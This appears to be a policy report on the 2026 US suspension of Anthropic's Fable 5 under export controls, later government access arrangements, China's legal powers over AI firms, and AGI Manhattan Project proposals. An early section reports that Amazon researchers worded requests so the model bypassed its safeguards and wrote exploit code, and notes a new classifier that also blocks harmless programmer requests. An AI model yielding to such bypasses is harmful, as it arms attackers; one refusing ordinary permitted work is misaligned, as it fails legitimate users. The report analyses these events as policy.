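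The clause that rules out mandatory licensing protects developers less than it seems to. It applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not win a lawsuit on the licensing clause alone.

Trump had cancelled an earlier signing on 21 May over concerns that the order would weaken America's lead in AI. That draft had a 90-day review period. The Next Web describes the review as mandatory, but EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* describes it as voluntary and lasting up to 90 days. If The Next Web is right, Trump dropped a compulsory review rather than just shortening a voluntary one by two months.

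### Why the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team alerted the White House.

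At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter cited export laws but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

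Since Anthropic could not check nationality that quickly, its American customers lost both models too, although the letter did not cover them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known, and argued that other public models could find them. Anthropic later reported that every model it had tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company stood to benefit from that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

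The government published no evidence for its side. A White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. The best argument for acting quickly is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so three days after the release, officials could not rule out that a wider bypass would give the public Mythos-level hacking skills. This justifies a short pause better than an 18-day one, because Anthropic and its partners could test the reported technique fairly quickly.

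Few people in government seem to have reviewed the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls and did not have to.

### How the restrictions ended

The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which the government credited the company with "significant progress". The exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

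Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, so the settlement made the product less useful to ordinary customers.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, so some accounts count 19 days instead of 18. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed in exchange for the withdrawal to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations.

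Anthropic also publicly committed to giving designated agencies earlier access to a new model and its safeguards when the model significantly advances abilities that matter to national security. The company said it will assign technical staff to work with government testers and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. This allocation resembles priority access to computing, but it covers only testing and research, and Anthropic decides its size.

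Anthropic might have promised some of this anyway, because it had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But it made these promises just after the government had taken its best product off the market, and it negotiated them with the government in private. Another developer can't tell from them what it would have to offer in the same position.

### How access inside the United States can be an export

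Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's regulations also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. Permanent residents don't count as foreign here. If a company in Texas shows an Indian engineer a controlled design for a jet engine, the law treats the company as having sent it to India, because the engineer could take the knowledge home.

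The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company in writing that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule or consulting the industry. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that such letters are confidential, but Bloomberg published this one four days after Anthropic received it.

Lutnick cited the department's authority to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He also cited its authority to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

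What a foreigner actually receives from an AI company makes a large difference to whether these rules apply.

| What the developer does | Whether it is likely to count as an export |
|---|---|
| Sends controlled model weights to a data centre in Canada | Yes |
| Lets a foreign engineer in California work with controlled weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Answers questions from a customer in Canada on a US server | Disputed |
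| Answers questions from a foreign student in Boston | Disputed |

The first two rows apply only if the department has lawfully placed the model under control. Nearly all of Fable 5's users had only hosted access, so they fall in the last two rows.

### How a company could challenge the directive

A challenger could cite the department's own past advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found those opinions still on the bureau's website. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that at least its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

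The government's best reply would be that access which lets a competitor reproduce a technology amounts to releasing it. A Chinese lab could copy part of Fable 5's ability without obtaining the weights, by sending the model huge numbers of questions and training a second model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this kind of copying, called distillation.

*Harvard Law Review* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a converted version called object code. Deemed export rules cover source code but exclude object code, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code. If the possibility of slow, difficult copying does not make object code an export, it's hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

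The government could also argue that some individual answers are controlled technology. Instructions for making a controlled weapon part might well qualify if a foreigner received them. But the letter did not mention such answers. It covered both models as a whole, including their use for translating emails or planning holidays.

The military intelligence rule is also a weak basis for the letter because it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered nationals of every country, including close allies such as Canada and Britain. The interim power over emerging technology has no geographical limit, so the government would probably rely on it more heavily in court.

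A developer could also make a First Amendment argument. Export rules exempt software that its developer has already made widely available, partly to protect the free exchange of information. Anthropic might have claimed this exemption for Fable 5 because it had released the model publicly. The government would reply that the public had received only the model's outputs, while the model itself stayed on private servers.

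Anyone who sues also faces a procedural obstacle, because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the general law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it made a poor decision.

On balance, the government has a good case for controlling model weights but a weak one for controlling answers from hosted models. Rozenshtein (2026) took a more favorable view of the government's position in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the authority plausible, but he wrote three days after the letter arrived, when the facts were still unclear.

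No court appears to have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge probably had little left to block. If a future directive also lasted only a few weeks, it might end before a court could rule on it.

### OpenAI's limited preview

The directive affected OpenAI within two weeks. On 26 June it planned to open its new model, GPT-5.6, to all customers, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" for users. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad release, a phrase that suggests approval more than advice.

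OpenAI did not need a licence, and the government does not appear to have threatened it publicly. OpenAI described the delay as a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted written rules rather than model-by-model decisions, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

### The unpublished framework

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed details outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether developers may share a covered model with foreign governments. Whether they may share one matters to Britain, for example, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before release.

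Critics say the White House now chooses who gets new models. Adam Conner made this argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. He worries that officials could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. His example is hypothetical, and he has no evidence that it has happened. The White House denies choosing who gets new models. Outsiders can't easily check either claim while the framework and the lists of partners stay secret.

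The NSA reportedly wants access to all new models, but the order covers only those that pass the cyber test, and only if their developers agree. Wider access would help the agency find dangerous abilities that the test misses, such as skill at designing biological viruses. It would also let an intelligence agency see every American developer's products before they go on sale.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

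On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. The accord does not give the government a claim on the companies' models.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its chairman. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon before the February ultimatum, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so it is closer to the president than the testing office CAISI,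 which is part of the Commerce Department.

The force has 120 days to recommend what the government should do, so its report is due in early February 2027 if that period began the day Trump announced the group. The force first met in mid-October and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It also reportedly planned to meet developers in December.

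So far Clayton has talked more about reporting than about access. He wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and is considering whether to require developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). One of his examples was a test in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Officials would learn from such reports what had gone wrong with a model, but a reporting requirement would not by itself let them try the model before release.

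Clayton has also rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with many harms. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the force's charter directs it to avoid overregulation. The force therefore seems unlikely to recommend formal licensing, although it could recommend making some current arrangements compulsory.

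### How voluntary the arrangement is

The system is voluntary on paper, since a developer that never contacts the government breaks no rule in the executive order. The version Trump signed was also weaker than the one in front of him in May. Anthropic had let officials test its models long before the order, which suggests companies see some benefit in it. Government testers can find dangerous flaws that a company has missed, and a company that has cooperated is less likely to surprise officials after a launch. White House adviser David Sacks said in June that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible, and the controls ended once Anthropic strengthened its safeguards.

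Conner and other critics reply that a request from officials who can shut down a company's product is not really a request. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, it had just seen Anthropic lose its best model for two weeks. OpenAI could have refused, but it had no published standard for judging whether a refusal would lead to a letter like the one Anthropic received.

The critics have the better argument about the timing of releases. A company may agree to a delay even if it thinks a directive is unlikely, because even a small chance of losing its main product for weeks would usually cost more than a short delay. But their claim that a full licensing system already exists goes beyond the evidence. The government has imposed export controls on one developer's models and publicly delayed one other release, and developers have launched many models since June. Conner himself accepts that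 the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The department acted three days after Fable 5's launch, even though Anthropic had worked with officials in the weeks before to test the model's safeguards. If developers conclude that sharing a model gives the government more reasons to block it, they may share less. The Atlantic Council raises this problem and suggests that the threshold for reviewing a model should not depend on what a company volunteers.

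It also recommends that Congress require a written finding of broad, continuing harm before the government suspends a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. Anthropic has likewise said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a clear statute. Such a law would make the present system less arbitrary, but it would also give the government a much stronger legal basis for withholding a model.

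### Early access without a right to use

These powers would let the government see a superhuman AI early and perhaps keep it from others. If the developer joined the framework, NSA testers might work with it for a month before any outside partner did, but only on the agreed terms. To demand more, the government would need a contract or a law that can compel a supplier, such as the Defense Production Act.

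The government could also combine the two powers by testing the model under the framework and then sending an export control letter that led the developer to cancel its public launch. For a while, the government might be the only outside user of the most capable system in the world. It would still depend on the developer, because export law can forbid a sale but can't require one. The developer could obey the letter by switching the model off for everyone, including the NSA.

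Export controls are also a poor way to keep a model from Americans. US customers lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checked customers' passports could have kept serving Americans. Axios noted in June that Fable 5 might return with identity checks, and a company that adopted such checks would be less exposed to a second directive.

The letter also did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models. The developer of a superhuman AI could obey a similar letter and still use the system to design its successor, although losing its foreign researchers would slow the work.

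The government's power to withhold a model is weakest for open-weight models. Export rules mostly exempt published software, and the government could not recall copies that people had already saved. It would have to learn about the model and act before publication, so the month of early access may be its only chance to withhold an open-weight model.

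## China's state funding and its legal claims on companies

China's government has stronger legal claims on a superhuman AI than the US government does, but the strongest apply only once it orders a defense mobilization or faces a direct threat. In ordinary times it relies on informal pressure, which companies can rarely resist. State money also appears to make up a much larger share of AI funding in China than in the United States. No public evidence shows that the Chinese government is running a single central project to build AGI.

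### Announced funds and money spent

Chinese officials often announce large funds, but the headline figures combine public money with money they hope to attract from others.

| Programme | Announced size | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Government guidance funds, all industries | 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) | Capital committed over two decades |
| National network of data centres | 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Projected total investment over five years |
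| Third national chip fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $50 billion) | Capital that shareholders promised, for use over many years |
| National AI industry fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) | The whole fund, not one year's spending |
| Guangzhou's AI fund, 2026 | 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) | City and district money plus outside capital |

Guidance funds invest state money in industries that the government wants to promote. The total in the table, from ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, also covers electric cars, renewable energy and telecoms.

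The $295 billion data-centre figure drew attention in June 2026, when Bloomberg reported it as a new plan. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had projected the same sum in January 2025 as the total investment that a set of guidelines would bring about. The sum comes to about $59 billion a year, roughly a twelfth of what four US technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

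A vice-minister of industry confirmed the size of the national AI fund in January 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Обемът на основната индустрия за изкуствен интелект в Китай*. The third chip fund is one of the AI fund's founding investors, so adding the two funds together would count some money twice. Another ministry official said the ministry would use the AI fund to encourage non-state investment, according to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*.

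The public share is smaller in Guangzhou's fund. Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader* reports that the city and its districts will provide at most 40 percent, or 8 billion yuan. The fund is starting with three smaller funds of 500 million to 3 billion yuan each, and it must earn at least 4 percent a year. A fund like this gets shares in a company and expects a profit, but it does not automatically get the company's AI model.

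China's national and local governments also pay for research and computing directly. China budgeted 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, but the total covers every field, and China publishes no breakdown for AI like the American one. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers to help companies rent computing. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure (王 and 邢, 2025, *网络安全法完成修改*).

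Estimates of actual spending are rough. Bank of America forecast that AI capital spending in China would reach $84 billion to $98 billion in 2025, with $56 billion coming from the government and $24 billion from internet companies, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). On that forecast, the state would pay for more than half. An older study from the research centre CSET, *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, found that public spending on AI research in 2018 was of the same order of magnitude as the US government's plans for fiscal 2020. It also found that guidance funds put at most a few billion dollars a year into private AI companies, and even that figure was probably too high. The two estimates differ partly because spending grew over the seven years between them, and partly because one counts data centres and the other counts research.

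### Why "private investment" leaves out much of the state's share

Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in China at $9.3 billion for 2024, less than a tenth of the US figure. Such numbers cover only part of China's effort, though people often cite them as if they measured all of it.

Suppose a start-up in Guangzhou raises 100 million yuan from a venture capital fund. The city provided 40 million of the fund's money and a state-owned insurer another 30 million. A database of investment deals may well record the full 100 million as private, although 70 million came from the state.

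Corporate spending figures also make state funding hard to measure. China Banking News cites researchers who expected Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the three big telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. The state controls all three operators. State banks also lend to technology companies, and investment figures do not include loans on easy terms.

Investment figures understate the state's share, and the announced size of a fund usually overstates what it will spend, but these errors do not cancel out exactly.

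### The duty to help intelligence agencies

The best-known legal claim is Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs their work can face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime.

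Scholars disagree about how far this duty goes. Murray Scot Tanner, an analyst of Chinese security policy, argued in 2017 that the law obliges companies to help with spying as well as to defend the country against spies. Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who translates Chinese laws, reads it more narrowly, because the help must be "in accordance with law" and Article 8 requires agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Lawyers for the telecoms company Huawei made a similar argument when foreign governments worried that the company would have to spy on its customers. The law professor Donald Clarke replied that the wording matters less than whether a company could refuse in practice, and he thought it could not.

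For an AI model, the text of the intelligence law partly supports Daum. A request from the Ministry of State Security for a model to sort intercepted messages would clearly concern intelligence work, but the law would not help the health ministry if it wanted the same model to design drugs. The law also lets officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings in some circumstances, but does not mention software. Clarke's point still matters more to a company's decision, because a founder who won the legal argument would have to go on working in China afterwards.

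### Requisition under the mobilization law

The National Defense Mobilization Law gives the state much more explicit powers. China's legislature revised it on 28 August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. According to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), a new provision commits the state to promoting "the application of advanced technologies in national defense mobilization".

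The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to mobilize. But if a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission may use the law's powers before the committee decides, as long as they report to it at the same time. President Truman claimed a similar emergency power in 1952, but the US Supreme Court ruled against him.

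The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) argues that the revision probably lets China use its mobilization law short of war. The older text, in Lexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010), already allowed emergency measures against a "direct threat" without requiring a war. The more important change lets the state also mobilize to protect its "development interests". An official could argue that losing a race to build superhuman AI would threaten those interests.

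The institute also says that the government may now "expropriate" property instead of requisitioning it. China Daily's summary lists both powers, so the law seems to have added expropriation without removing requisition. The difference is large for a company because expropriation takes ownership, while requisition normally means temporary use.

NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), the April draft of China's revised National Defense Mobilization Law, would let governments at county level and above requisition civilian resources after a mobilization order if stockpiles could not meet the need in time. Every organization would have to accept requisition. The draft exempts little beyond people's homes and necessities, and what care homes and similar institutions need. The final law has 82 articles to the draft's 80, so some details may have changed.

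It is unclear whether this covers model weights. The draft defined civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods, which plainly includes a data centre. Another article mentioned technology, data and software, but only to require suppliers of these to serve military research and production first. If an arms maker used Alibaba's model to design drones, Alibaba would have to answer its requests before a bank's. A lawyer for Alibaba could argue that the drafters would have named software in the definition if they had meant to include it. Officials might answer that a file of weights counts as "other goods".

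If model weights count as resources that officials can requisition, the draft went further than the Defense Production Act (DPA). It let officials order changes to requisitioned resources to meet military requirements, and the organisation assigned the work had to finish it on time. The drafters were probably thinking of modifying ferries to carry tanks, but officials could use the same wording to order a developer to retrain a model without its safeguards.

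The draft could also require men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform "national defense service", which includes supporting military operations. Specialists could be called on at any age. An AI engineer might therefore have to keep a model running for the army.

Samantha Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, concludes that the system treats models such as Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, as assets the state can mobilize. That seems to describe the planners' aims correctly, but it is less certain that the requisition rules support her conclusion. No known case has tested those rules on an AI model.

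### Registering models and exporting technology

China requires early access to some AI products. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Inspectors can ask about the training data and methods, and the company has to give them technical help. The rules mainly limit what a chatbot may say, and they give officials no right to use the model for their own work. They also don't apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research, so a developer could train a superhuman AI without registering it.

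Export rules let the government withhold technology from foreigners. The commerce ministry lists technologies that need an export licence, and added some kinds of AI in 2020. TechNews' *中國加強監管海外投資，限制 AI 高科技人才外流* (2026) reports that further rules in July 2026 tightened control over companies expanding abroad.

The Chinese government has already asserted authority over an AI start-up that had moved abroad, and over two of its founders once they were back within its reach. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which also cites a report that officials barred two of the co-founders from leaving China during the investigation.

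### Party committees, small shareholdings and travel limits

The state exerts much of its influence over companies without formal orders. Chinese companies must let Communist Party members organise at work, and most large technology companies have a party committee. In a private company the committee usually has no formal vote on business decisions, but it gives officials a regular way to communicate with managers.

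The state also holds small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a major AI developer. The investor appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, a right that a 1 percent stake would not normally carry. Officials appear to have wanted influence over news and video content, and there is no public evidence that they have used the board seat to obtain an AI model.

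The clearest recent example in AI is the government's decision in 2026 to require some leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The Straits Times, relaying Bloomberg's anonymous sources, reports that officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank. In September, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relayed a further Bloomberg report that some executives' spouses and children now need approval too, even for short trips.

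Some of this now has a published legal basis. Under rules that took effect on 15 September, officials can stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*, citing the news agency Kyodo, adds that the rules also cover Chinese citizens at foreign companies and that nobody yet knows how officials will enforce them.

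Travel limits protect researchers' knowledge, which is the hardest thing for a state to seize. They may also backfire by giving ambitious engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission to travel.

### One superhuman model in each country

Suppose Moonshot in Beijing and Anthropic in San Francisco each finish training a superhuman model in the same week. Neither has released its model, and each company's government wants to use it first.

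| | Anthropic and the US government | Moonshot and the Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| In peacetime | A priority order under the DPA, if Congress keeps it in force, though it may not cover an unreleased model | A request for help with intelligence work, backed by informal pressure |
| In a war or emergency | Seizure of plants under a wartime law that fits AI poorly | Priority supply, requisition and expropriation, though the rules may not cover weights |
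| Staff | The DPA cannot make them work for the government | The state can limit their travel and, after mobilization, call them up |
| Payment | The normal price for an order, or market value for property it takes | "Fair and reasonable" compensation for direct losses |
| Refusal | The company can refuse on limited grounds and ask a court to block the order | The company has few legal grounds and little prospect of a court blocking the order |

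The *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (China Daily, 2020) sets the rule for compensating "direct" losses. These would probably include damage to a data centre, but not customers Moonshot might lose to Alibaba while the army was using its model. American courts have sometimes made the government pay for lost customers.

Moonshot could in principle sue over a requisition or the compensation for it. But Chinese courts do not hear challenges to "acts of state" in national defense, and the decision to mobilize would probably count as one. The Communist Party also oversees the courts. The revised mobilization law does contain conditions, but a company would struggle to enforce them. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* quotes Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs a Taiwanese security company, calling the law "a blank check", which is too strong as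 a description of the text.

Moonshot would probably cooperate long before the state had to assert a legal claim. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer publicly refusing the military and suing, as Anthropic did.

### Whether China is running a central AGI project

Some American advocates of a government AI project assume that China already has one. The best evidence is that the state plans and pays for much of the industry. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that the plan reasserts central control over where companies build computing capacity. The city of Beijing also supports an institute whose stated aim is general AI, and the travel limits on private researchers are nearly the same as those on nuclear scientists.

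But a central project would need one organisation with authority over the main researchers and chips, and nobody has publicly identified one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a looser system, in which Beijing signals what it wants, local governments and private investors supply money, and many of the ventures fail. China's main AI programme, "AI Plus", aims to spread AI through the economy. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, the programme's targets include 70 percent use of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027, and serve as signals to officials and companies. A government that cared only about reaching AGI first would have little reason to set such a target.

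DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot compete with each other and have published the weights of many of their models, which foreign governments can download as soon as the Chinese army can. A state determined to have first use would presumably have stopped the companies from publishing them.

None of this rules out a secret project. The US government hid the Manhattan Project from almost all of Congress. But a similar Chinese project would need huge numbers of advanced chips, which US export controls have made scarce. The state might have to take them from private developers, which would probably attract attention. The available evidence fits the view that China subsidises many competing companies and keeps the power to commandeer the winner. It gives little support to the argument that the United States must centralise its AI development because China already has.

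## Proposals for an AGI Manhattan Project

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have created a government project to build AGI. The three best-known American proposals would rely on private companies to build AGI, and none settles who would own the model weights. A shortage of private money is no longer a good reason for such a project. If it received the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, it would get about $133 billion a year, less than a fifth of what four technology companies planned to spend in 2026. The government has more to offer in security, electricity and legal powers. But a single national project would give China an obvious target and could give a president control of a superhuman AI with few effective checks.

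### Three designs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to wide attention in June 2024 with a long essay called *Situational Awareness*, which was more a forecast than a proposal. He predicted that AI systems would soon do AI research themselves, that superintelligence could arrive by 2030, and that the government would take charge by 2027 or 2028, once officials realised what was at stake. He thought the labs, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, much as the Department of Defense works with Lockheed Martin, and that the companies would join more or less voluntarily. He did not expect the government to seize the labs outright.

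Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made an official proposal. Its first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Agencies would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually provides money a year at a time, and companies that must order turbines three years ahead want a longer commitment. The commission also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority for orders under the Defense Production Act. This may not need a new law while the act is in force.

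The recommendation is very short. It does not specify which agency would run the programme or who would own the weights, so the contracts would have to define ownership.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) goes into much more practical detail. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and special forces operators. Most of them are anonymous and much of the text is blacked out, so outsiders can't check many of the claims.

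One proposal puts the Department of Energy in charge because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear weapons. But most of the specialists consulted for it, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project from day to day. The department would therefore supervise while the AI companies did the research.

Private investors would keep paying for more capable models, and would get the profits if the project built a model it could safely sell. The government would pay for security, research on controlling the system, and oversight, because investors have little reason to fund these properly. Harris and Harris want Congress to provide this money without an expiry date, so that a stopgap budget like the present one could not freeze the project.

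| | Aschenbrenner's forecast | The commission's recommendation | Gladstone AI's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies, probably with money from Congress | Congress, through multiyear contracts | Investors for the models, the government for security, control and oversight |
| Who holds the weights | A joint venture with the government | Not specified | No owner specified, but on an isolated network |
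| Who commands | National security officials | The executive branch, with no agency named | The Department of Energy supervises and companies do the work |
| Legal power needed | Agreements with the companies, and funding | New contracting authority, and DX ratings under the DPA | Funding that does not expire, and agreements with the companies |

All three depend on companies' willingness to take part. If Google declined, the government would have only its existing powers, which would let it buy computing time from Google but probably not merge Google's researchers into a national laboratory.

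### What Congress has enacted on AGI

So far Congress has only asked the Department of Defense to plan for AGI, not to fund its development. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI. Section 1535 required the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and send Congress a report by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Its senior defense officials must forecast AI's development, study what rivals are developing, and write policy for advanced systems, including those "approaching artificial general intelligence", according to ETO, a research group at Georgetown University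 that tracks AI laws.

Section 6601 of the act is closer to what advocates of a national project want, though it leaves AI models with their developers. Lawfare describes it as requiring the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

The defense policy act for fiscal 2027 was still unfinished on 1 December. The House had passed its version in July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed to open debate. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme for reporting AI failures across the Department of Defense. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the committee version also included a framework for getting AI models onto the department's networks faster. Neither article mentions an AGI project. Lau,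 Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by late November lawmakers were arguing about whether to add limits on selling AI chips to China.

The next Congress seems more interested in overseeing AI than in building it. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a bill so it would require audits when AI systems help build their successors.

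The administration does not appear to be planning a government-run AGI project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, but his department's Genesis Mission mainly applies AI to science. In September 2026 the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

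### What a Manhattan-sized budget would buy

The $133 billion is 0.4 percent of today's US output, the same share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts a defense budget of $1,072.7 billion at 3.22 percent of output, which implies total output of about $33.3 trillion.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how large a training run a national project could manage. Berg and Ho assume a budget of $244 billion a year. This is twice the Manhattan Project's share of the economy because they base it on NASA's whole budget at the peak of the Apollo programme. The table shows their calculation.

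| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware | $586 billion of hardware |
| Assume that each year's chips give 30 percent more computing per dollar | As much computing as $779 billion would buy at 2025 prices |
| Multiply by 22 billion operations per second for each dollar | 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second |
| Run the chips for 100 days | 1.5 × 10^29 operations |
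| Assume that the chips reach 40 percent of their top speed, then double this for less precise, faster arithmetic | 1.2 × 10^29 operations |

At the Manhattan Project's own share of the economy, the same sum gives about 6 × 10^28.

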